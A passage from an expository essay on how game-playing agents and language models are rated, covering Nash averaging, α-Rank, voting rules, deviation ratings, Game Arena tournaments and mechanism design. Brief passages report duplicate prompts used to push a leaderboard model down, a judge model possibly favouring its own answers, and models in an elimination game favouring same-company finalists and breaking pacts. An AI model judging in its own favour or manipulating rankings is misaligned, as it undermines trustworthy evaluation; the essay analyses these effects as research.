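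| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the extended version picks the right one in all three. This is a qualitative improvement, beyond the closer fit expected from two extra numbers per program. However, three numbers per agent do not produce a single order. The split between transitive and cyclic parts also still changes when agents are copied, as the table of log-odds shows. *On the Limitations of Elo* removes the requirement that the transitive part be an Elo score. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), this version finds at most one transitive component in a game but possibly many cyclic ones.

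### Nash averaging

To deal with copies, Balduzzi and colleagues use another game to choose the opponents' weights. Two imaginary players each pick an agent, or a mix of agents, to compete for them, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their choice will win. If one agent has better than even odds against all the others, both players pick it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is again one third of each. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

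With the second scissors player, the mix becomes 1/3 rock, 1/3 paper and 1/6 for each copy of scissors. Rock's rating is −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0, and the other three players also rate 0. A hundred copies of scissors would still make up one third of the mix. The rating is still an average payoff, but the tester no longer chooses how much each opponent counts.

The tester therefore also can't treat some opponents as more important, which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. They also show that a small change in results can change the ratings sharply. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 82 percent of the time, while C beats A 50.5 percent of the time. This is a cycle, so all three have a rating of 0. If A instead beats C 50.5 percent of the time, A beats both of the others, the mix consists of A alone, and B's rating drops from 0 to −1.5. B has gone from joint first to clear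 last because the results between A and C changed by one percentage point. In a real tournament, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The method can also give no weight to most of the evidence. When testers compare agents on tasks, the second imaginary player picks tasks instead of agents and looks for the hardest mix. Lanctot and colleagues applied this to eight learning programs that had played 54 Atari video games. Only four of the games received weight, and four programs tied for first place. When they added scores from a human and a random player, the weight moved to a different set of four games, which shared only one game with the first set, and the human replaced one of the programs in the tie. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues took a similar tie to suggest that programs were not yet better than people at Atari. That conclusion seems too strong, because a tie can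 arise whenever each contestant is best at something.

### How long a population keeps an agent

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) rates agents using a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. The model starts with a finite population whose members all play like the same agent. Very rarely, one member switches to another agent's way of playing. Members then copy one another, favoring those with higher payoffs, until the new way of playing takes over or disappears. An agent's rating is the long-run share of time that the population spends playing like it.

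If the newcomer's payoff is higher by *d*, the probability that it takes over is

(1 − e^(−*αd*)) / (1 − e^(−*mαd*))

where *α* sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If *d* is 0, the probability is 1/*m*. In their rock-paper-scissors example, *m* is 50 and *α* is 0.1. With payoffs of 1 and −1, paper takes over a population of rock players with probability 0.18, while rock takes over a population of paper players with probability 0.00001. The population therefore moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending a third of its time at each.

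Unlike the earlier proposal to weight opponents by their own success, this method gives the same result from any starting population, because rare switches can always move the population from any agent to any other.

Adding a copy of an agent can still change the ranking. If there are two scissors players, a population of paper players has two possible invaders instead of one and is replaced twice as fast. By the formula, the population then consists of rock players 40% of the time, paper players 20%, and each copy of scissors 20%. α-Rank captures the cycle but places rock above paper because scissors was entered twice. It also gives a score near zero to every agent that dies out, so it reveals little about the order among weaker agents.

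The main advantage of α-Rank is that it works for games with many players, unequal roles and payoffs that are not zero-sum, where finding a Nash equilibrium is often impractical. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, includes it partly for this reason. The calculation still grows quickly, because it covers every combination of agents across the roles. Ten candidates for each of six roles make a million combinations. *α^α-Rank* (2019) proposes an approximation meant to make such cases practical.

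### Treating each game as a vote

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Their method resembles Alexander's proposal that environments should vote, but it uses a finite list of voters, so it can produce actual results.

Suppose A, B and C compete in five events. C finishes above A in three events and above B in three, while A finishes above B in four. A therefore wins 2 + 4 = 6 of its ten comparisons, and C wins 3 + 3 = 6. Elo gives A and C the same rating because their totals are equal. Many voting rules would choose C because it is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others head to head.

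When there is no Condorcet winner, the rules can give different results. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which assign each agent a probability of being chosen so that a majority would not, on average, prefer any other set of probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets one third. If someone adds a second scissors, the two copies share that third, and rock and paper keep theirs. Each copy's probability is then a poor guide to its rank, but the set of joint winners is still correct. To rank all the agents, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the procedure with the rest.

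On the Atari data, all 54 games still count toward the ranking, and a program called Rainbow comes first under all nine voting rules tested. Under Nash averaging, it had tied with three other programs.

They also tested how well voting predicts results on 31,049 games between people of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. They repeatedly ranked the players using about 28,000 games and checked the order against the other 3,000. Two versions of approval voting, which count how often a player finishes in the top two or three, made fewer errors than Elo, as did Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, made more errors than Elo. These results support voting as a method, but not the copy-proof rules in particular, because the comparison included none of them.

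Like Alexander's method, voting discards the size of each difference, so a program wins the comparison if it is slightly better than its rival in 28 Atari games and far worse in the other 26. Copying a task still gives it a second vote. Lanctot and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the tester give important tasks more weight.

### Ratings that ignore copies in any game

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend protection against copies to games with any number of players and any payoffs in *Deviation Ratings*. They imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies at random and tells each player which strategy to use. If no player could gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always using the same strategy, the mediator's probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium. A strategy's deviation rating is the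 average change in payoff for a player who always uses it while the others follow the mediator.

Many such equilibria may exist, so the method selects the ratings in steps:

1. It finds the mediator's probabilities that make the most tempting deviation as unattractive as possible.
2. It fixes the ratings of the strategies that set this limit.
3. It repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies until all of them have a rating.

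The game of chicken is an example, with the same payoffs as before (if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash). The best mediator tosses a coin to decide which driver goes straight and tells the other to swerve. Drivers who obey average 0. A driver who always swerves averages −0.5 and one who always goes straight averages (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, and these averages are the deviation ratings of the two strategies.

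Now suppose the list of strategies contains ten copies of swerving and one of going straight. Averaged over the whole list, going straight earns (10 − 10)/11 = 0 and swerving earns −1/11, so going straight ranks first. The deviation ratings remain −4.5 for going straight and −0.5 for swerving, because the mediator can use any of the copies in place of the original.

Like the share of the attainable payoff, this measure holds the others' play fixed, so it ignores how real opponents might react to a driver who always goes straight. Marris and colleagues accept that their approach often produces ties. They tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 if they choose the same move, and the winning moves earn different amounts. Plain averages ranked rock first, but ranked scissors first when the population was filled with strategies close to paper. Deviation ratings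 ranked the three moves equally in both cases.

### Redundant prompts in rankings of language models

The problem of copies takes a new form on open-ended leaderboards for language models, where users submit prompts, two models answer each one, and a judge picks the better answer. A model's Elo rating then depends on which prompts people submit and which other models take part.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how duplicate prompts affect rankings, using 500 prompts and 17 models. They added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies, it fell well down the Elo ranking. In the rankings that Liu and colleagues propose, it stayed first even with 500 copies.

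Liu and colleagues' method is a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two each choose a model. The player who chooses the prompt scores higher when the two answers differ clearly in quality, so prompts that every good model answers equally well have little influence. Because such a game can have many equilibria, they select one that spreads probability evenly across the options, counting copies of an option as one when they measure evenness. When they used the usual measure of evenness, adding copies changed the rankings again.

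The experiment shows that Elo is easy to manipulate, but it is weaker evidence that the new ranking is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Making the ranking insensitive to copies would not remove that bias. The guarantee that copies don't change the ranking also holds only for perfect copies, although the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were only similar.

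Copies can also influence which models developers build. If 60 percent of the prompts test programming and 40 percent test writing, the same improvement raises a model's average one and a half times as much in programming as in writing. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, developers who kept adding the model with the highest Elo rating ended up with models that specialized in whichever skill the prompts overrepresented. Adding prompts chosen to separate the average pair of models increased this specialization. When the developers followed the equilibrium ratings instead, the models improved across several skills. The simulated models were lists of skill levels, so the simulations illustrate the incentive but don't show how strongly it affects real companies.

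Liu and colleagues object to voting because it protects against copies of models but not copies of prompts. Whether this is a defect depends on why a prompt is common. If one person submits a thousand copies to promote a model, they should not count a thousand times. But similar requests from many different users may show what people need, and a rating that treats them as one request discards that information.

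### Where cycles occur in real games

How much these repairs matter depends on how common cycles are. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that games such as Go contain very long cycles. Their proof relies on a way of playing that nobody who wanted to win would use. Two players use their early moves to each tell the other a code number, then look up in a prearranged table who should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any cycle. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for 47 code numbers and Go for at least 2^1000, so Go has a cycle at least that long.

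Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also measured cycles among more ordinary strategies. For each game, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how far a search algorithm looked ahead and changing its random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose. After every pair had played, the researchers found the Nash equilibrium of the results and put all the programs in it into one cluster. They removed that cluster and repeated the process with the remaining programs until none were left. Earlier clusters are stronger. A program alone in its cluster beats or ties with every program in later clusters, while a large cluster suggests many cycles.

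In the real games the researchers studied, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of Go, the clusters were small among the strongest and weakest players and largest in the middle, so a drawing of them looks like a spinning top. The researchers suggest that mediocre players have many styles that beat some opponents and lose to others, while very good players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. Blotto, a game from the theoretical literature in which players divide their forces between several battlefields, did not fit the pattern. Its clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because strong players need to randomize among more and more arrangements.

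*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) grouped chess players by Elo rating, treated each group as one strategy, and found a similar shape. The shape appeared whether the researchers measured a cluster's strength by average rating or by win rate. But grouping players by rating may hide cycles between individuals in the same group.

The main weakness of Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence is the sample. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, and the researchers admit they could not sample them evenly. Their programs also differed mainly in how far they searched, the kind of difference most likely to produce a clear order. Such a sample is unlikely to include an opponent designed to exploit a particular program.

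KataGo's first adversary beat KataGo under computer rules, but human amateurs easily beat the adversary, and KataGo beats those amateurs. If these were the only three players, Nash averaging would give all of them a rating of 0, and they would form a single cluster. A program far above human level can therefore belong to a cycle, although this one appeared only after researchers had used a lot of computation to look for it.

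### A property of the agent or of the population

A rating that ignores copies can still depend on which other agents are in the population. Suppose we add a new move, the well, to rock-paper-scissors. The well beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Rock gets the same results against scissors and paper but loses to the well, so the equilibrium mix drops rock and becomes one third each of well, paper and scissors. With payoffs of 1 and −1, rock's Nash average falls from 0 to −1/3. The well is not a copy of another move, so a copy-proof rating is supposed to respond to it. But rock is no worse at the original game, since its results against paper and scissors haven't changed.

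An agent's chance of beating a particular opponent depends on the two agents and the rules. Combining those chances into one order requires a population of opponents and a weight for each. Elo uses the population as given, Nash averaging and deviation ratings derive the weights from an equilibrium, and α-Rank derives them from a model of evolution. All four are utility-based, because they use only the results of games. Comparing agents by the strategies they can play would leave always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors unranked, because none of them can play another's move.

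Whether strength belongs to the agent therefore depends partly on the game. An agent that beats every opponent likely to be entered ranks first in almost any population, and a single rating works well for the strongest chess programs playing against people. When agents beat one another in a cycle, the choice of opponents can produce almost any order. Exploitability avoids this choice but, as the case of KataGo showed, barely distinguishes a superhuman program from a beginner. For most comparisons, the full table of who beats whom is more informative, and a single rating is suitable only where the cyclic part is small.

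## Whether strength in one game carries over to another

A single rating may describe chess players well without showing how good they are at anything else. A tester can average an agent's results over many games, much as Legg and Hutter's definition does over environments. If strength in one game tends to go with strength in others, most selections of games will produce roughly the same ranking. Otherwise, which agent comes first will depend largely on which games the tester selects. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and psychologists inferred a general factor of intelligence from this pattern. Researchers can check for a similar pattern in recent tournaments between language models.

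### Ten games in one ranking

Most of the data come from Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 147,015 matches in ten games. Five are board games in which players can see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, where players try to join all their pieces into one group. Players can't see the opponent's cards in poker, the opponent's stones in Dark Hex, or how much the opponent values each item in Bargaining. In Word Association and the Coin Game, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another. None of the ten games resembles Werewolf, where players win by lying about who they are, so the ranking provides little evidence about deception beyond bluffing at poker.

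The ranking uses a utility-based definition of strength. Each match counts as a win, a draw or a loss, and a formula equivalent to Elo's turns the results into ratings. All ten games carry equal weight. Reducing matches to wins and losses can change what a game rewards. In Bargaining, two players divide a set of books, hats and basketballs, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the player with more points wins, a model can turn a loss into a draw by refusing a deal worth 6 points to itself and 7 to its opponent, although it gives up 6 points by doing so.

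Playing every pair of models equally often would have taken 384,200 matches. Plomecka and colleagues instead used a scheduler that repeatedly estimates, within each game, the confidence that one model in a pair is better than the other. A pair keeps its full quota of matches, 40 in most games and 200 in poker, at confidence levels up to 95 percent. Above that, the quota shrinks to about half at 99 percent and to zero at 100. They checked the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average and put 98.9 percent of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament.

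Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Google also runs the arena, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere, though not evidence of bias. The same four models lead under six of the seven methods the researchers tried for combining the games, so the top of the ranking doesn't depend much on the method. However, none of the top three has a poker rating, and only 26 of the 39 models have ratings in all ten games.

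### How far the ten games agree

A model's overall rank can differ greatly from its rank in a single game. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first in six of the nine games it played and second in two others, but last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It used about 46,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so its low rank may reflect a problem with its replies rather than a poor grasp of the game.

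The average gap between two models is 92 Elo points in the overall ranking and 235 points within a single game. Under the Elo formula, the stronger model would win 63 percent of matches with a 92-point lead and 79 percent with a 235-point lead. The overall gaps are smaller partly because a lead in one game can offset a deficit in another.

The following table uses rank correlation to compare the models' ratings in each game with their ratings in chess. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order in both games, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The last column shows how much planning each game requires, as judged by a panel on a scale from 0 to 5. Chess scores 4.9.

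| Game | Rank correlation with chess | Planning required |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| Word Association | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Four in a Row | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| Coin Game | 0.72 | 3.0 |
| Checkers | 0.66 | 4.4 |
| Lines of Action | 0.63 | 4.7 |
| Bargaining | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.43 | 4.0 |
| Poker | 0.34 | 2.9 |

All nine correlations are positive, as one would expect if a common factor existed. The two lowest depend heavily on a few odd results. The correlation for Dots and Boxes rises to 0.55 without Gemini 4 Carbon, and the one for poker rises to 0.58 without Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rank sixth and seventh at chess but are the two worst models at poker.

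Models' performance in chess correlates more strongly with their performance in Word Association, a game of giving and guessing verbal clues, than with their performance in checkers. If models had separate talents for planning and for language, chess would probably correlate more strongly with checkers. Poker and Bargaining both require players to reason about hidden information and about each other, yet their correlation is only 0.39, barely higher than the correlation between poker and chess.

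A simulation by Plomecka and colleagues provides evidence against a single scale. They removed each model in turn, re-entered it as if it were new, and drew its results from the ratings for each game. The top three models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual overall ratings because the simulated scheduler gave them a larger share of matches against close opponents. If one number described a model's strength in all ten games, the choice of opponents would not systematically change its rating.

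### Six skills scored by 15 raters

Plomecka and colleagues also break each model's results down into six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. To do this, they asked 15 AI researchers with an interest in games, none of them an author of the paper, to score how much of each skill every game requires. Chess received 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, while Word Association received 1.22 for planning and 4.56 for language.

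To score a model on a skill, the researchers multiply its average margin over other models in each game by how much the game requires that skill, then average the results over the games. Suppose a model played only chess and Word Association, and won 60 percent of its matches at chess and 40 percent at Word Association. Its margins would be 0.1 and −0.1. Its planning score would be (0.1 × 4.93 − 0.1 × 1.22)/2, or about 0.19, and its language score would be (0.1 × 0.13 − 0.1 × 4.56)/2, or about −0.22. The researchers then rescale the scores for each skill so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

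These profiles resummarize the results and don't test the skills separately. Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on all six skills despite finishing last in Dots and Boxes, which the raters scored 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no current rating in Word Association, so their language scores come entirely from Bargaining, poker and chess. The less familiar games also had fewer raters. All 15 scored chess, but only three scored Lines of Action and only three scored the Coin Game.

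### Effort and test set-up

Two agents with almost equal overall ratings can have very different strengths. In the first release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In their matches against each other at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus won 54, drew one and lost 13. But Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches, and in Bargaining it won eight, lost two and drew 12.

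Opus and Sol may differ in effort as well as ability. Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games that Opus dominated, while Sol used more than twice as many as Opus in poker and Bargaining. But more reasoning did not always help. In the Coin Game, Opus used three times as many tokens as Sol, and each won seven matches. Of all the models, Gemini 4 Carbon costs the most per turn, about 28 cents, yet GPT-6.1 Sol ranks sixth at 2.4 cents.

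A model's rating also depends on its harness, the software that presents the position to the model and reads the move from its reply. Plomecka and colleagues entered eight models again with an updated harness, and the models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Over the same period, the ratings of 15 unchanged models moved by between −27 and 19 points as new opponents joined. The largest gain, by Claude Opus 4.6, was more than the average difference between two models in the ranking. The code around a model also made a difference in the Concordia Contest.

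A better harness may help a model in every game, which could create the appearance of a common factor. A faulty harness could hide one by spoiling a capable model's results in a single game. Familiarity could also explain why a model does better in some games than in others. Models have presumably read far more about chess than about Lines of Action, and a model that has memorized good chess openings doesn't have to work them out.

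### A game of persuasion among 49 models

The Game Arena results can be compared with those from a very different game. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had 49 language models play 999 elimination games modelled on the television series *Survivor*. Each game has seven players with anonymous names. In each of the first five rounds, the players hold private conversations, make a speech to the group and vote to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. To win, a player has to survive the votes without antagonizing the players who will later judge it.

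Strength here means winning the whole game, since second place earns no credit. Murphy gives each model a skill *λ* and assumes that its chance of winning is its skill divided by the sum of all seven players' skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes first with a skill of 5.64 (95 percent interval 3.73 to 7.97), ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 should win 5.64/11.64, or 48 percent, of its games. It won 68 of the 152 games it played.

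The Agent Island ranking covers only one game, so it can't show carry-over by itself. But 11 of its models appear under the same name in Game Arena, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.45. GPT-5.5 is the best of the 11 in both. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which rank second and fourth of the 11 in Game Arena but eighth and last in Agent Island. Without them, the correlation would be 0.92, but this is weak evidence because they were singled out after the results were known.

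Such differences may arise because votes depend on who is voting. Eliminated players from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support that finalist than players from other companies were. The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 points for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but none of these three estimates was clearly different from zero. Since the players were anonymous, models may simply find arguments in a familiar style more convincing. Murphy acknowledges that this preference conflicts with the scoring method, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. The effect is probably too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead, because an OpenAI voter adds only about 0.16 of a vote, out of five, to an OpenAI finalist's total.

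Willingness to break promises may matter more. In one game that Murphy published, a player noticed that two others were using nearly identical phrases in their speeches and accused them of coordinating. Three of the five remaining players then voted the accuser out, including the eventual winner, with whom the accuser believed it had a pact. A model that kept such pacts more strictly might win less often without being less capable. The models received no reward for winning, so they might also behave differently if more were at stake.

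### Five games and differences in temperament

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, measured such differences in behaviour directly. They paired ten freely downloadable models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in five classic games. Each pair played 300 independent single rounds of each game. Strength is again based on utility, but here it is the average payoff itself, scaled from 0 (the lowest possible payoff in the game) to 100 (the highest).

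| Game | What the players do | Best model | Best score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Dare or swerve | Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 69.6 |
| Colonel Blotto | Divide a budget between battlefields | Granite 4.1 3B | 50.6 | 48.5 |
| Cournot duopoly | Choose how much to produce, where more output lowers the price | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 7.8 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt a stag, which takes two, or a hare, which takes one | Qwen3.5 35B | 77.2 | 56.1 |
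| Vickrey auction | Bid in secret; the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid | Granite 4.1 3B | 74.3 | 69.4 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. One of the two smallest models comes first in three of the five games. Its lead in Colonel Blotto means little, though, because nearly all the models spread their budgets evenly. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, is best at Cournot duopoly and second-worst at chicken. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between these two games is about −0.19.

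If a general ability grew with model size, larger models should do better in most games. Mammadli and colleagues found a correlation between size and performance of 0.66 in Cournot duopoly, 0.24 in Colonel Blotto and 0.12 in the stag hunt. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the Cournot result is the only convincing one, and barely so. The researchers suggest that Cournot duopoly requires more reasoning because its equilibrium is harder to find.

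A general tendency to compete aggressively or hold back could also explain that result. Suppose the price equals 12 minus the two firms' total output and production costs nothing. Two cautious firms that produce 3 units each earn 18 each. If one of them produces 4.5 instead, it earns 20.25 and the other earns 13.5. If both produce 4.5, each earns 13.5. A firm that always produces a lot therefore does well among cautious opponents, even if it has never worked out the equilibrium. In the experiment, the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back.

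The same kind of habit can lower a model's score in chicken. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of rounds and scored 69.6, while the 3B and 30B versions never dared and scored 87.5 and 87.3. Because the 8B version is between the other two in size, the difference looks more like one of habit than of ability. The high scores for swerving also depended on the opponents, since a model that dared would come first if all the others swerved.

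Temperament may also carry over between games. Mammadli and colleagues took seven measures of each model's behaviour, such as how often it dared in the game of chicken and how much it bid in the auction. Two underlying traits, which they interpret as competitiveness and trust, account for 69 percent of the differences between models. Part of that figure would arise by chance with ten models, and some of the measures come from the same game. But the result shows that a factor common to several games need not reflect ability.

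Models in Game Arena differ in similar ways. In a sample of 2,000 poker hands between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus bet or raised in 50 percent of its actions and Sol in 29 percent. Sol won more of their matches, but betting and raising often might work better against opponents who fold too easily.

### What would show a common factor

Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the overall ranking ten times, leaving out a different game each time. The recalculated rankings' agreement with the full ranking stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the same order. This shows that no single game determines the ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking would predict results in a new game, because each recalculated ranking shares nine games with the full one. A stricter test would calculate ratings from nine games and use them to predict the order of the models in the tenth.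 Ratings from the other nine games would have predicted a strong result for Gemini 4 Carbon in Dots and Boxes.

Ideally, the game to be predicted should be one that nobody had written about when the companies trained the models, which would rule out familiarity. All the models should use the same harness and token limit. To check for temperament, the tester could ask every model to play once boldly and once cautiously. If the models' ranking stayed much the same, differences in boldness could not explain it. If the ranking changed as much between the two instructions as it does between games, much of the apparent difference in strength could be a difference in style.

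Even a successful prediction could have a simpler explanation. The 39 models in Game Arena range from small, cheap ones to the largest available and span several generations. Companies improve many skills at once when they release a new model, so even unrelated skills would be correlated across such a group. To rule this out, a tester could compare models of similar age, size and cost, or train one model on a single game and see whether it improves at the others. The second test would be more direct because it changes the model's strength in one game while keeping its age, size and developer the same.

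## What the designer of a mechanism assumes about the participants' ability

A tester can measure ability by watching agents play, but someone who designs an auction or a school admissions system has to make assumptions about it beforehand. The same rules can produce different results with more or less able participants. Suppose Ana values a painting at $100, Ben values it at $80, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. If both naively bid their full values, Ana wins and the seller gets $100. If Ana works out that Ben will bid $80, she can win by bidding $81, and the seller gets $19 less. If both misjudge how far below their values to bid, and Ana bids $60 and Ben $70, Ben wins even though he values the painting less.

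Designers have dealt with this by choosing rules that leave little room for skill, by planning for participants who reason to a particular depth, or, when the participants are programs, by choosing what the programs try to achieve.

### Rules with one best strategy

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values the object at $10, the payoffs from three possible bids are:

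| Highest rival bid | Bid $7 | Bid $10 | Bid $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $10 is never worse than bidding another amount, whatever the rivals do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if every participant has such a dominant strategy, which in an auction means bidding one's true value. Ismail's gamingproofness adapts this idea to scoring games. Foreseeing every rival bid would not earn a bidder more than bidding $10, so the pattern-spotter's skill doesn't help here. The truthful bidder's share of the attainable payoff is 1 against any opponents. Li (2017) adds in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that participants gain nothing from spying on one another.

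These benefits depend on participants recognizing the dominant strategy, which many fail to do. They do better in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, who then pays the current price. Planning to quit at $10 is equivalent to a sealed bid of $10, but the clock makes it easier to see why this is best.

Li explains the difference with a stricter property. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing. If the clock stands at $7, quitting brings 0 for certain, while staying until $10 brings at least 0. Above $10, staying cannot bring a gain, and quitting brings 0. A sealed bid of $10 fails this test because it might lose and bring 0, while a bid of $11 might win at $6 for a payoff of 4. The comparison is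 unfair, since a bid of $10 would also have won at $6, but to see this, the bidder must compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a participant can recognize as dominant without reasoning case by case. This participant knows the possible results of each choice but not which result of one choice corresponds to which result of another. The underlying definition of capability is strategy-based and resembles Jia and Rinard's, except that the less able player has a simplified view of the whole game rather than of its payoffs.

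Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Each group played either sealed-bid or clock auctions for ten rounds. Later, each student received one of four money prizes whose values they all knew. In one version, they submitted ranked lists, and a computer went through the students in order of priority, giving each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. Ranking or picking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy in both versions, but it is obviously dominant only when students take turns.

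| Measure | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prize games with a wrong outcome, rounds 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. With sealed bids, it was larger than the roughly $4 the winner could expect to earn if everyone bid truthfully. The prize results are more surprising, because the students only had to put four sums of money in order. In another experiment with prizes twelve times as large, 40 percent of list games and 8 percent of turn-taking games still ended with the wrong outcome. The most common mistake was listing the second-best prize first, as if to avoid competition for the best one.

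Li calls this preliminary evidence. Bidders in the clock auction also see how many rivals remain, and students who take turns see which prizes are left, so the experiment does not separate the effect of obvious dominance from that of clearer information.

Some useful rules also have no obviously strategy-proof version. In top trading cycles, each participant brings an item and points to the owner of the item they like best. When participants point to one another in a circle, they trade. Suppose Ana prefers Ben's item to Cleo's, and Cleo's to her own. If Ana truthfully points to Ben, he and Cleo might trade with each other and leave Ana with her own item. If she points to Cleo, she might get Cleo's item. The best result of lying therefore beats the worst result of telling the truth. Li uses this argument to prove that no version of top trading cycles is obviously strategy-proof with three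 or more participants.

### Allowing one step of prediction

Even ordinary strategy-proofness can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller would part with an object for $20 and a buyer would pay up to $45. If nobody subsidizes the trade and either side may refuse it, a strategy-proof rule has to set the price without consulting either person. If that price is $50, the buyer refuses, and the two lose a possible gain of $25.

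Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, consider a rule that treats the $50 as a cap and lets the seller choose a lower price. Suppose the seller believes that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $60. The seller's expected gain from a price of *p* is then (*p* − 20)(60 − *p*)/60, which is highest at $40. Lowering the price from $50 to $40 raises the seller's estimate of the chance of a sale from 1/6 to 1/3. The buyer accepts the $40 price and gains $5, and the seller gains $20.

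Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if participants can choose well using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and the certainty that the others are rational. Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, and so are some others. In trade between two people, the strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one person proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses. If the seller proposes, she has to think about what the buyer would pay, but not about what the buyer believes about her.

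The additional freedom matters even more in voting. With three or more alternatives, a voting rule in this setting is strategy-proof only if one voter decides everything. A strategically simple rule can let one voter choose two alternatives and the others decide between them by majority.

Börgers and Li again make a strategy-based assumption about ability. Participants must be able to predict other people's choices from those people's preferences, but they don't need to predict anyone else's predictions. The assumption fails if the buyer refuses a profitable offer out of annoyance, because the seller sets her price expecting the buyer to accept any profitable offer.

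### Unequal sophistication in school admissions

Rules that reward skill may harm less skilled participants. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign children to public schools, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, admitting them in order of priority. If the school has seats left, it considers those who ranked it second, and so on.

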